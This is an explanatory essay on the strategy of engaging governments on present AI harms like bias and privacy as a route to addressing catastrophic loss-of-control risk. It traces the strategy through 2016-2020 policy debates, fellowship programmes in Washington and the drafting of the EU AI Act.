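# Using near-term AI concerns to lead governments to long-term AI risk

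## What the strategy is and the situation it was designed for

In the near-term-first strategy, people who fear a catastrophe from future AI systems begin by engaging governments on the problems of present ones, such as bias, loss of privacy, unsafe products and harm to children. They do this partly because they hope the expertise, laws and public bodies that governments build for these problems will later help reduce the risk of catastrophe. The rival approach, called the direct approach, is to tell officials and the public openly about catastrophic risk from the start. The near-term-first strategy developed between about 2016 and 2020 among a small number of researchers and advocates in the United States, Britain and Brussels.

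Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one far more capable than people. The main fear is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. At worst, this would be an existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, followed the philosopher Toby Ord in defining that as a risk of human extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "Long-term risk" usually means catastrophic or existential harm from highly capable AI.

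### Governments and AI from 2016 to 2020

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an early general statement of American policy on AI. The committee that wrote it considered superintelligence and concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy", a line quoted the same day in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). Longer extracts appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. The committee reasoned that general AI was at least decades away, and that for now the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether the fears were right or wrong. It wrote that the best way to build capacity for the speculative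 risks was to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, while funding some research on the longer term.

That last piece of advice, which came from a government, is very nearly the near-term-first strategy. But the committee treated the overlap as a reason to leave superintelligence out of current policy, whereas the strategy's supporters treat it as a reason for people who worry about superintelligence to work on privacy and safety. MIRI still called the result "very promising", which may suggest that it had expected little.

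Few others in Washington wanted even that much. Barack Obama told *Wired* that most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the "singularity", the supposed point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence (reported in World Economic Forum, 2016). The White House had also invited written comments, and MIRI reprinted a selection. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. Stephen Smith, replying for the main American association of AI researchers, reported that most of the field doubted the prospect of superintelligence and wanted policymakers to hear about "the real science of AI". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, reported that many speakers at the White House's public events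 that year put short-term concerns ahead of AGI, although the institute thought that the two overlapped.

Over the next four years governments became much more interested in AI, but hardly more interested in superintelligence. By February 2020 some eighty sets of AI principles were in circulation. American agencies had begun to deal with algorithms in the housing market, self-driving cars and diagnostic software. The European Commission had appointed a group of 52 experts, whose 2019 ethics guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, including privacy, transparency, fairness and technical robustness. None of the seven headings mentions catastrophic risk, but people whose main subject was human extinction helped with the guidelines. One of the experts was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines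 published*. Two of the centre's researchers, Avin and Belfield, commented on the draft in *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*.

Nicolas Moës was doing similar work in Brussels, representing The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Perry (2020) interviewed him for *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy*, a Future of Life Institute podcast, where he said of AGI risk that "it's still too early to be talking about this in the policy rooms". He and his colleagues had found a couple of policymakers keen to discuss it, but he said putting it forward was "politically not feasible". He explained that many policymakers saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, so they responded badly to a pessimistic opening.

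He also thought that a policy window, a short period in which a government is ready to act on an issue, had just opened. People who raised superintelligence in Brussels in 2020 risked having their concerns dismissed, but if they waited for a better moment, they might miss the years in which the European Union wrote its first AI law. They could avoid both problems by working on the issues that officials did want to discuss.

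### Two sets of concerns and two communities

By 2018, the people who studied the effects of AI had split into two camps. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on the radically transformative systems that might follow. He traced the split to the field's history. Early researchers expected machines to think like people soon, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines. When the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, celebrities took up its warnings, and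 the majority working on practical systems objected.

Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the hand-wringing over superintelligence was a distraction from real problems, above all the sexism and racism that developers were building into machine-learning systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists often argued on ethical grounds that if future lives count as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a small chance of a catastrophe that ends them outweighs almost any present problem. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that leads futurists to pass over racial bias also makes racial bias wrong.

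Cambridge researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, as disconnected from less certain concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They wrote that people who care about the long-term concerns should attend to the near-term ones, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who care about the near-term challenges could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those who focus on the long term.

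This claim concerns only influence between issues. The near-term-first strategy depends on a stronger claim, that a government working on near-term issues will move on to long-term ones. For example, a privacy law might affect the long term by changing how companies collect data for the next thirty years, without any official ever taking up catastrophic risk.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

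Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge objected to the labels themselves. In everyday use, wrote Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, the two words bundle together four different things, each of them a matter of degree:

| Dimension | What people call "near-term" | What people call "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
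| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far into the future |
| Certainty | Fairly certain, well understood | Uncertain, speculative |
| Extremity | Effects at any scale | Especially large-scale effects |

A single author could mix definitions from different rows. In a 2017 careers guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise, or grow much larger, once AI is far more advanced. The confusion also led people to rebut claims their opponents had not made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for example, tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence coming soon.

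Prunkl and Whittlestone worried most about the questions that fall between the two bundles. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequalities for generations. That problem is "near-term" by capability and "long-term" by impact, so neither camp feels responsible for it. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated essay from the University of Cambridge, recommends studying the next five to fifteen years for a related reason, the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them.

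The four dimensions also help explain how the use of the labels has changed since. In 2016 the White House committee thought general AI was at least decades away. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute around then, recalled in an interview with Filan (2025) that AGI had seemed "clearly decades away, if not centuries in some people's opinion". By the time of the interview he was discussing forecasts of 2030 and 2035 and calling for a pause in AGI development. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) described AGI as likely to be built soon, "possibly within years". For people who share that view, the danger is no longer long-term in date. It remains extreme, and others still dispute how certain it is. The term "long-term risk" is still used, but it now refers to the severity of the harm.

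The near-term-first strategy depends on how far off the danger is. Jared Brown, the other guest on Perry's podcast, estimated that governments typically turn their attention to an issue no more than once every five or ten years. If the danger is several decades away, a government would have time to pass a law on present harms, see how it works, and extend it at the second or third revision. If the danger is five years away, there may be time for only one round, and the government would have to extend the law almost as soon as it had passed it.

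The two camps have changed less than the forecasts have. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and a co-author still found the AI ethics and regulatory communities struggling to "think two thoughts at the same time", and warned that society might manage neither kind of risk. Some groups on the presentist side have since taken a more mixed position. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that works on the harms of automated systems, accepts long-term risks as serious in its statement *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It objects only to making AGI the sole focus while highly capable models already need governing.

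### The four steps

No single author drew up the near-term-first strategy as a complete plan. Its parts come from a handful of people, several of whom worked together:

- Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, wrote about reconciling the two camps and about measures that serve both.
- Moës, an economist by training, and Brown, a former analyst at the research service of the US Congress who became the Future of Life Institute's adviser on government affairs and also advised Baum's institute, made the case for joining in current policy work.
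- Aguirre, who now directs the Future of Life Institute, came to the question through autonomous weapons.
- Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, both researchers in AI policy, looked for terms on which the two camps could cooperate without settling their differences.

Taken together, their arguments form a chain of four steps, and each step depends on a condition.

1. **Specialists gain a hearing on a present problem.** Officials must want outside advice on that problem and must accept it from people whose chief worry lies elsewhere.
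2. **The government adopts measures or laws.** It must act before its attention moves on, and the specialists' advice must make a difference to what it adopts.
3. **Mandates and institutions are in place.** A mandate is the set of purposes and powers that law gives to a government body, and the body must keep its powers, staff and budget through changes of government.
4. **The government widens its work to catastrophic risk.** The legal text must reach that far, and officials must have the will and the skill to use it in time.

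Suppose an engineer who worries about loss of control helps a transport ministry write testing rules for self-driving cars. The ministry adopts the rules and sets up a forty-person office to enforce them. Ten years later, a company builds an AI system that can run a whole logistics network and that the company's staff cannot reliably switch off. The strategy has worked if the office, or its successor, has the authority to demand tests and the competence to judge them. If the office's mandate covers only vehicles, or its best engineers have left for industry, the strategy has failed, even though the first three steps succeeded.

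Because each step depends on the one before it, the probabilities multiply. If every step has a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance; at 90 per cent per step, it has about 66 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and do not by themselves favour the direct approach, which has uncertain steps of its own. But they show why early success is weak evidence that the later steps will succeed. Invitations to expert groups and newly passed laws are easy to count, but widening, the step that sets the strategy apart from ordinary work on AI policy, is the hardest of the four to observe. A government might also take up catastrophic risk for other reasons, such as an accident, so widening that follows near-term work does not prove that the work caused it.

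The first three steps can be worth taking for their own sake. Safer cars, for example, save lives whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Shared measures and hidden aims

The near-term-first strategy differs from support for measures that reduce present harms and catastrophic risk at once, though people often confuse the two. Baum calls the present advantage of such a measure a co-benefit. His example from technical research is a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems, which both the near-term and long-term camps praised because the problems it covers matter for current and future systems. Supporters of such a measure can give both reasons in public. They also avoid the weakest step in the near-term-first strategy, because the measure reduces both risks from the day it takes effect and nobody has to widen its scope later. One law may contain both kinds of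 provision, such as a duty to test every model for dangerous behaviour and a privacy rule whose only long-term value is the regulator it creates.

The strategy is also distinct from concealment. An adviser who works on bias this year, and hopes that the resulting agency will deal with loss of control later, has chosen which problem to address first and has told nobody anything false. Moës and Brown explained their reasoning on a public podcast whose host opened by naming the extinction of life as the institute's concern. But the strategy can come close to concealment, because Moës advised leaving AGI out of policy discussions for the time being, and an official in those discussions might never have heard the podcast. If the official asks why the adviser cares about the subject, the adviser can give the whole answer and still be following the near-term-first strategy, but giving only the convenient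 half would be deceptive.

Being candid with officials leaves open what the adviser owes to people who campaign against AI's present harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone observed that a person who believes society should help its worst-off members first has reason to work on AI and social justice whatever the prospects for superintelligence. Such a person may welcome the adviser's support for a law on AI bias but, on learning the reasons for it, object to their cause being used as a first step towards work on long-term risk.

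## How work on present problems builds access, expertise and shared measures

### Measures that people want for other reasons

Some measures against catastrophe have so many present advantages that officials may adopt them without thinking about catastrophe. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, tried to work out how much such measures could achieve. The far future argument is that people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of civilisation over the next thousands, millions or even billions of years. Baum accepts it but doubts that it motivates many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved twenty years from now at 25 per cent a year, and lives saved a century from now at 8 per cent. Compounded annually, those rates make one life today worth about 87 lives in twenty years, or about 2,200 in a hundred years.

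Baum offers two other ways to persuade people. Almost every catastrophe on his list could happen soon, so preventing it would also protect people alive now. Many precautions also have co-benefits, an idea he took from climate policy. He also suggests mainstreaming, a disaster management technique that builds precautions into work people are already doing. For instance, a coastal town revising its street plan can allow for hurricane floods, even if it would never have paid for a separate flood programme.

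Baum applied this approach to eight kinds of global catastrophe. The table lists some of his examples beside costlier actions that he thought might be justified only by concern for the far future.

| Kind of catastrophe | Action with present advantages | Action that may need the far-future argument |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Energy-efficient buildings, which save money | A high carbon tax |
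| Pandemics | Better public health services, useful in outbreaks of any size | A permanent blockade of large islands |
| Large-scale violence | Peacemaking, which also helps the economy | Immediate nuclear disarmament |
| Natural disasters | Food stockpiles, useful in smaller disasters too | Drilling around supervolcanoes to draw off heat |
| Emerging technologies, including AI | General technology regulation, prompted by other worries | Giving up the technology |

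He concluded that society could reduce a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without appealing to the far future. He gave no figure for the remainder and called for quantitative research. His estimate also covers all eight kinds of catastrophe together. AI appears only as one of several emerging technologies, and he found only limited co-benefits for it. Worries about other technologies might lead to general regulation that also covers AI, and people might want an AI that is "friendly" to humanity because it would be useful.

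A person who expects loss of control within five years can want a halt to AI for their own sake, without caring about the distant future. But a halt still means forgoing the benefits of AI, and no co-benefit is large enough to make up for that to officials who doubt the danger. Easier measures have a limit too. A health ministry that prepares for ordinary influenza will buy enough vaccine for that, but a much worse pandemic would need more. Baum explains how to get a precaution started, but co-benefits alone may not persuade governments to do enough.

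### Changing who works on AI and who governs it

In his 2018 paper on reconciling the presentists and futurists, Baum suggested that the two camps had more in common with each other than with researchers who pursue AI purely for its intellectual interest. Both could therefore try to make it normal for AI researchers to work for the benefit of society. He advised starting with near-term concerns such as discrimination, medical safety and military uses, because researchers already accept that these matter and can work on them without believing in any speculative technology.

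Baum expected this norm to help with long-term risk in two ways, the first of which depends on the norm lasting. Researchers may one day work on what is now long-term AI, and if they still feel responsible for the effects of their work, they will naturally address the dangers of those systems. Baum pointed out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have lasted. But laws and decades of campaigning supported those norms, so they show only that a norm can last. A new professional norm among computer scientists may be weaker. Baum's norm also does not specify which harms matter most, so a researcher could follow it for a whole career while working only on fair lending.

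The second way is through ethical reflection. People who ask whom their work affects may start to consider future generations, and Baum observed that many futurists had arrived at their views this way. This is good evidence that some people shift their focus, but it doesn't show how many others thought just as hard about ethics and stayed with present problems.

Near-term policy had already required legal scholars to learn how AI systems work, for example when they wrote about who is liable for a self-driving car's accident. Baum expected it to create demand for AI specialists inside government as well, where they could stop officials from mistakenly banning something useful or permitting something dangerous. His models were two American fellowship programmes, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineers' association IEEE-USA, which place scientists and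 engineers in government for a limited time. He also wanted permanent posts. Companies pay AI specialists far more than governments do, but Baum hoped the norm of working for society would persuade some to accept the lower salary.

Baum's last suggestion was to write policy in general terms so that it stays relevant when the technology changes. Following the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, he gave the example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Such a rule could apply to almost any future system, but someone would have to decide what "beneficial" means each time, so the results would depend on the people applying it. General wording therefore increases the need for the expert staff whom Baum thought governments would struggle to hire.

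### Which advisers officials will consult

Moës and Brown were more interested in the advisers than in the researchers. Moës told Perry that an AI policy specialist in Brussels typically gets involved when an official who has heard that the specialist knows about AI asks for a position paper or invites them to a workshop or an expert group. In 2020 those requests concerned present problems. The specialists who answered them were getting to know officials and learning how to be useful.

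Moës argued that when more general AI systems arrive, officials will turn to these same people, who by then may have ten, fifteen or even twenty years' experience of regulating the field. A newcomer who understands loss of control better "cannot just walk in and claim authority". Officials may also regard specialists who talk only about AGI safety as irrelevant and stop inviting them. Those specialists then gain less experience, which makes the next invitation less likely. Moës said that, as a result, the number of advisers who both worry about AGI and have a government's trust would grow more slowly. He thought Brussels was already becoming a closed circle in which everybody knew each other and few listened to outsiders. Brown thought the field was still somewhat more open than that.

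Moës also described how little technical knowledge he found in policy circles. He still met people at policy conferences who believed that developers could make an AI explainable just by being told to. Of the 705 members of the European Parliament, he knew of one former programmer, whom he expected to have much more influence than other members if put to work on AI. This helps his case, because even a modest expert can become valuable. But it also weakens the claim that influence takes ten years to earn, because officials who suddenly need to understand AI may listen to a newcomer if hardly anyone else understands it.

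An adviser who started in 2020 would reach the ten-year lower end of Moës's range in 2030, which is also one of the dates in the AGI forecasts that Aguirre discussed in 2025. Such a long apprenticeship makes most sense for people who think AGI is further away or who started early.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Access is less useful if the two camps give officials opposite advice or spend meetings arguing about whether superintelligence is possible. Stix and Maas wanted to let the camps work together without settling that argument, so they borrowed a method from constitutional law. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

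Suppose three judges have to decide whether a city may forbid a march. One believes free speech exists to protect democracy, another believes it exists to protect each person's dignity, and the third distrusts grand theories. They may never settle their differences, but all three can agree that the city must allow this march because it allowed a similar one last year.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for using the method. The disagreement must be intractable, meaning that nobody is likely to settle it soon or that the parties lack the time to work through it. Both sides must also want to solve the same urgent practical problem. They thought AI policy met both conditions, and supported the case for unity with examples from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence. They admitted that others might dispute the urgency or think that a proper discussion could settle the disagreement.

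They suggested several subjects on which the camps could agree:

- **Publication of risky research.** Some people worry about criminals and disinformation now, and others about the open development of much more advanced systems, but both may want researchers to think harder before they publish.
- **Military uses of AI.** Activists, lawyers and organisations from both camps, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on this for years.
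- **Disinformation.** A society that cannot establish basic facts will handle both elections and catastrophes badly.
- **Hidden influence over people.** Limits on it protect citizens' freedom today, and they might also prevent a group from using AI to fix its own values in place for good.

Stix and Maas also listed the method's weaknesses. An agreement may collapse when the technology changes and the parties discover that they wanted different things. It may also cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. They worried most about agreements on vague principles, such as "responsible AI", which would hide the disagreement without changing anything in practice. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, did find a use for abstract agreements. People who disagree deeply can adopt a constitution that promises "freedom of speech"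 and leave its meaning for courts to work out later. AI principles usually have no courts to interpret them.

The method therefore conflicts with Baum's advice to use general wording. A more general rule may stay relevant for longer, but both camps can also more easily sign it while expecting different things from it. A law could perhaps combine the two approaches by opening with a broad purpose and then setting specific duties that the regulator can update.

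Writing in 2023 about the dispute between the near-term and long-term camps, Sætra and Danaher wanted the two sides to discuss their disagreement rather than set it aside. They proposed using standard corporate risk management, in which an organisation places each risk on a grid by likelihood and severity, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Bias might be rated very likely and moderately harmful, and human extinction unlikely and extremely harmful. They noted that a chemical company can prepare for a spill next month and for the end of its business model at the same meeting.

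The grid makes it harder to argue that one risk should get all the attention, but it requires the camps to assign probabilities to events they have argued about for years. Some critics also see choosing which risks go on the grid as a political act. Sætra and Danaher acknowledged this objection and doubted that people who see talk of extinction as a cover for a sinister agenda would fill in the grid.

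### Audits and open models

People concerned about present harms and people concerned about long-term risk might both support mandatory independent audits. A law could require every company with a powerful AI model to let an outside auditor test it before release, and allow a regulator to block the release if the results are bad. To gather evidence of discrimination, the auditor could give the model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The regulator could then act on any difference in the results before an employer buys the system. The law would also be useful to people who fear loss of control, because it would give outsiders a right to examine models and give a government body some practice in refusing permission to a large company.

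Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a similar account of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The tests can show whether a model produces offensive text, but also how it acts in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Tokson, Arbel and Lin add that lawmakers can respond to a new threat more easily by amending an existing law on present harms than by starting from nothing.

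The camps would still have to divide the auditors' time. Suppose the regulator can pay for 1,000 auditor-days a year, and that checking a hiring tool takes 5 days while thoroughly examining one of the most advanced models takes 200. The regulator could check 200 hiring tools, five advanced models, or some mixture, and people who supported the same law may disagree about which to choose. They may also disagree about timing. Discrimination often appears only after customers start using a system, so campaigners against it need audits to continue after release. Loss of control could begin while the company is still testing the model internally, in which case an audit just before release would come too late. An agreement that calls only for "independent audits" leaves these questions undecided, so it is closer than it looks to the vague kind that Stix and Maas feared.

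The two aims can conflict directly over whether companies should publish model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Many people who care about present harms want companies to publish them, because independent researchers can then look for bias without asking permission, hospitals can run the model on their own computers and keep patients' records there, and small firms depend less on a few large ones. The same freedom worries people who fear catastrophe, because users can train the safeguards out of a published model, and no company or government can recall every copy if it turns out to be dangerous.

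Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development and other kinds that are hard to regulate, which they consider an advantage. A campaigner who supports open models because they weaken the largest companies would consider it a loss. Others who focus on present harms, such as people working on deepfakes, may want to restrict open models because of those harms.

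Sunstein would advise the camps to look for a more specific agreement. They might agree that companies may publish the weights of less capable models, and that approved researchers may study the most capable ones under supervision. That would satisfy a researcher who wants to look for bias, but not a small firm that wants its own copy of the best model. Above some level of capability, the weights are either public or not, so one side loses. An adviser who entered policy through work on present harms may then have to oppose the people who helped them get there.

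### Expert groups and funded fellows

Jaan Tallinn's membership of the European Commission's expert group is limited evidence that early participation leads to influence. He had helped to found CSER years before the Commission appointed him, and he did not have to earn his seat by working on privacy, though his career as one of the engineers behind Skype may have helped. His appointment suggests that officials were more willing than Moës feared to admit people known for worrying about long-term risk, but it does not show that they adopted his views. Moës told Perry that the group was deeply divided, and that some members preferred to leave even fairness and safety to self-regulation because they believed society would notice problems and correct them.

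The Future Society, Moës's organisation, had brought Americans and Chinese together at a technology summit in June 2018. He recalled that it had little trouble getting guests, partly because the subject was business. By 2020 he and his colleagues had contacts, invitations and a couple of policymakers who were keen to discuss AGI. This was roughly what he had argued would happen in the early years, but it fell far short of a policy on catastrophic risk.

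Washington offers a larger test, because donors there have paid for the kind of in-house expertise that Baum wanted. The best-known account is a *Politico* investigation from October 2023, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. *Politico* found that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were the closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was helping to design a licensing scheme for AI, had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

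A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay fellows in this way. Critics still saw a conflict of interest, and some feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from rules on more immediate harms. That would be almost the opposite of the near-term-first strategy, which is supposed to start with immediate harms.

Many such fellows come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which finds one- or two-year placements for people with technical knowledge, mostly in AI and biotechnology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon as a year old in November 2023 and named Open Philanthropy as its first funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later put Open Philanthropy's first grant at $2.9 million and reported another $11.8 million in 2023 from a second organisation run by the same couple as Open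 Philanthropy. For comparison, Lazzaro reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

The fellows' work on export controls provides the clearest link to catastrophic risk. According to the Washington Examiner, one fellow supported controls on behalf of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, studied whether controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office around the time he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

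These cases show that people with technical training can reach influential offices and stay in government afterwards, but not that work on bias or privacy got them there. Horizon's money and selection process replaced the long apprenticeship that Moës had described, and did so within about a year. Their allies were also different. Chip controls are a good example of agreement without shared reasons, because they appeal both to people who fear dangerous AI and to people who fear the Chinese military. But the allies in this case were national security hawks, and neither side had to take an interest in algorithmic bias.

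### Whether advisers change their subject

An adviser who enters government to work on one issue may end up working on another. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that each fellow's work is "entirely driven by their host organization". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of secret influence, but it is disappointing for a donor who hopes to reduce catastrophic risk, because a fellow worried about losing control of AI could be assigned to broadband subsidies for two years. A person close to Horizon also said that the fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. They may have changed their minds in government or held those views when they applied.

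Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme was still working in policy or public service, but cautions that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. The figure doesn't show whether fellows were still working on AI, or on its most extreme risks. Measuring whether their focus drifted would require asking the same people, on arrival and again several years later, what worried them most and how they spent their working week.

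TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced 15 fellows for 2026, whose subjects include data privacy, cybersecurity and energy as well as AI. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Most congressional staff who handle AI also cover several other subjects and rely on committee staff for technical knowledge. An adviser in that position has to deal with whatever is urgent that week, which seldom includes long-term risk unless there has been an incident or a bill is due.

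The fellowships have grown. Binghamton University's invitation to apply for the 2027 intake, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), mentions a community of more than 100 Horizon fellows and alumni. But expertise that depends on temporary staff is easily lost, and even a permanent office may not last. In 1995, the Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed Congress's own technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) called for Congress to rebuild it. Committee staff can also lose their jobs when an election changes the majority, since the majority party hires most of them.

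Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was the first House member to recruit a full-time AI specialist for his own staff, as far as Irwin could tell. He advertised the job in October 2026, after backing two AI bills. The first, which he introduced in June, would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. The second, which he co-sponsored in July, would require leading companies to keep the ability to shut down their models.

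## How early law shapes later law: the EU AI Act

The people who write a law may leave government within a few years, but the law usually stays in force. Moës and Brown therefore attached great importance to path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to limit and shape later ones. They told Perry in February 2020 why people worried about AGI should help write laws on bias and product safety, and described several ways an early law could affect a later one.

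The first comes from lawmakers' limited time. If governments return to a subject only every five or ten years, as Brown estimated, someone who brings a brilliant idea three years from now will probably find that the main law has just passed. Moës added that lawmakers are unlikely to reopen a law while it benefits most people.

When lawmakers do return to a subject, they tend to reuse existing text. Moës said that they almost copy and paste passages on fairness, deception and fundamental rights into later legislation. He hoped that a passage on "robustness, corrigibility, and value alignment" might be reused in the same way ten or fifteen years later, even if its supporters had lost all influence by then. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off, and an aligned one pursues the goals that people intend. Like Baum, Brown wanted such passages, which he called evergreen,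 to be general enough to still apply after the technology changed.

Foreign governments may copy the text too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way the EU's rules spread abroad because its market is so large. Moës had seen it happen with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Large American companies adopted its rules to keep their European customers, while Brazilian, Japanese and Indian legislators came to the European Commission for the text. Brown pointed out that California had reproduced much of it in its own privacy act. But he thought criticism of both laws might lead other governments to act first next time, with different rules.

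The EU AI Act is a good test of these predictions, because the EU was about to write it when the two men spoke and many of its drafts are public.

| Prediction from 2020 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| First laws are sticky | Lawmakers soon reopen the law or change its basic categories |
| Lawmakers copy safety wording forward | Later drafts drop the wording, or later safety rules come from elsewhere |
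| Advisers can secure evergreen text early | Important new systems fall outside the text |
| Other countries copy the EU | Other governments write different rules or none |

### A law about products, 2018 to 2021

The Commission's expert group began work in 2018. Its 2019 guidelines contained a short passage on longer-term concerns. A footnote gave AGI and superintelligence as possible examples and added that many people thought them unrealistic. The passage led to no requirement. The group also wrote a self-assessment checklist for companies, which Moës thought might at most influence a court one day.

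Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had by then promised a law on the human and ethical implications of AI. Moës traced the promise to her short campaign for the job, when the public was angry with technology companies and industry was complaining that the EU had done nothing about AI. The Commission published its white paper, a set of policy options, on 19 February 2020, the day after Perry's podcast came out. Its aims were to get more people using AI and to deal with the risks of certain uses.

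The proposed law followed in April 2021. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, it was meant to make AI systems safe and consistent with fundamental rights, and to stop member states from splitting the single market with 27 sets of rules. The proposal banned a few practices. It also listed "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring people for credit, and required suppliers to meet standards of data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness before selling a system for such a use. For AI inside machinery, toys or medical devices, inspectors would check that systems met these standards as part of existing product-safety procedures. Most other AI faced light requirements or none.

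Several of these standards closely resemble the expert group's seven requirements from 2019, so Moës was right about copying, at least over two years. The proposal even required something like corrigibility, since whoever oversaw a high-risk system had to be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. But this applied only to the listed uses, which included ranking CVs, and people don't generally fear being unable to stop a program that does that.

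The Commission described its basic choices as "future-proof", but its memorandum limited legal intervention to problems that already existed or could reasonably be expected "in the near future". This left little room for catastrophic risk. The proposal also offered "a single future-proof definition of AI". Seven months later, the member states' governments rewrote that definition to exclude ordinary software.

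### From exemption to regulation, 2021 to 2024

A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Such models fit badly into product-safety law, which starts from a product's intended purpose. The purpose of a CV-screening tool is clear to the regulator, but a company that sells access to a language model may not know whether its customers will use it to write poems or sort job applications.

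EU governments first dealt with general-purpose AI systems, which now cause the most concern, by exempting them from the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) added an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would trigger none of the Act's requirements. Slovenia drafted this compromise text that November while chairing the governments' negotiations. The draft also excluded AI systems used solely for research and development.

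Early wording does not always last. The exemption for general-purpose AI survived for about a year. In spring 2022 France, which had taken over the Council presidency, drafted duties for these systems. On 6 December the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to them, leaving the details to the Commission. ChatGPT cannot explain this first decision to regulate general-purpose AI, because the governments' ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

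In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", who would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. EU governments were less united, and that November France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate such models themselves through codes of conduct, partly because they hoped European developers such as Mistral would catch up with American companies. The negotiators settled on binding rules in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

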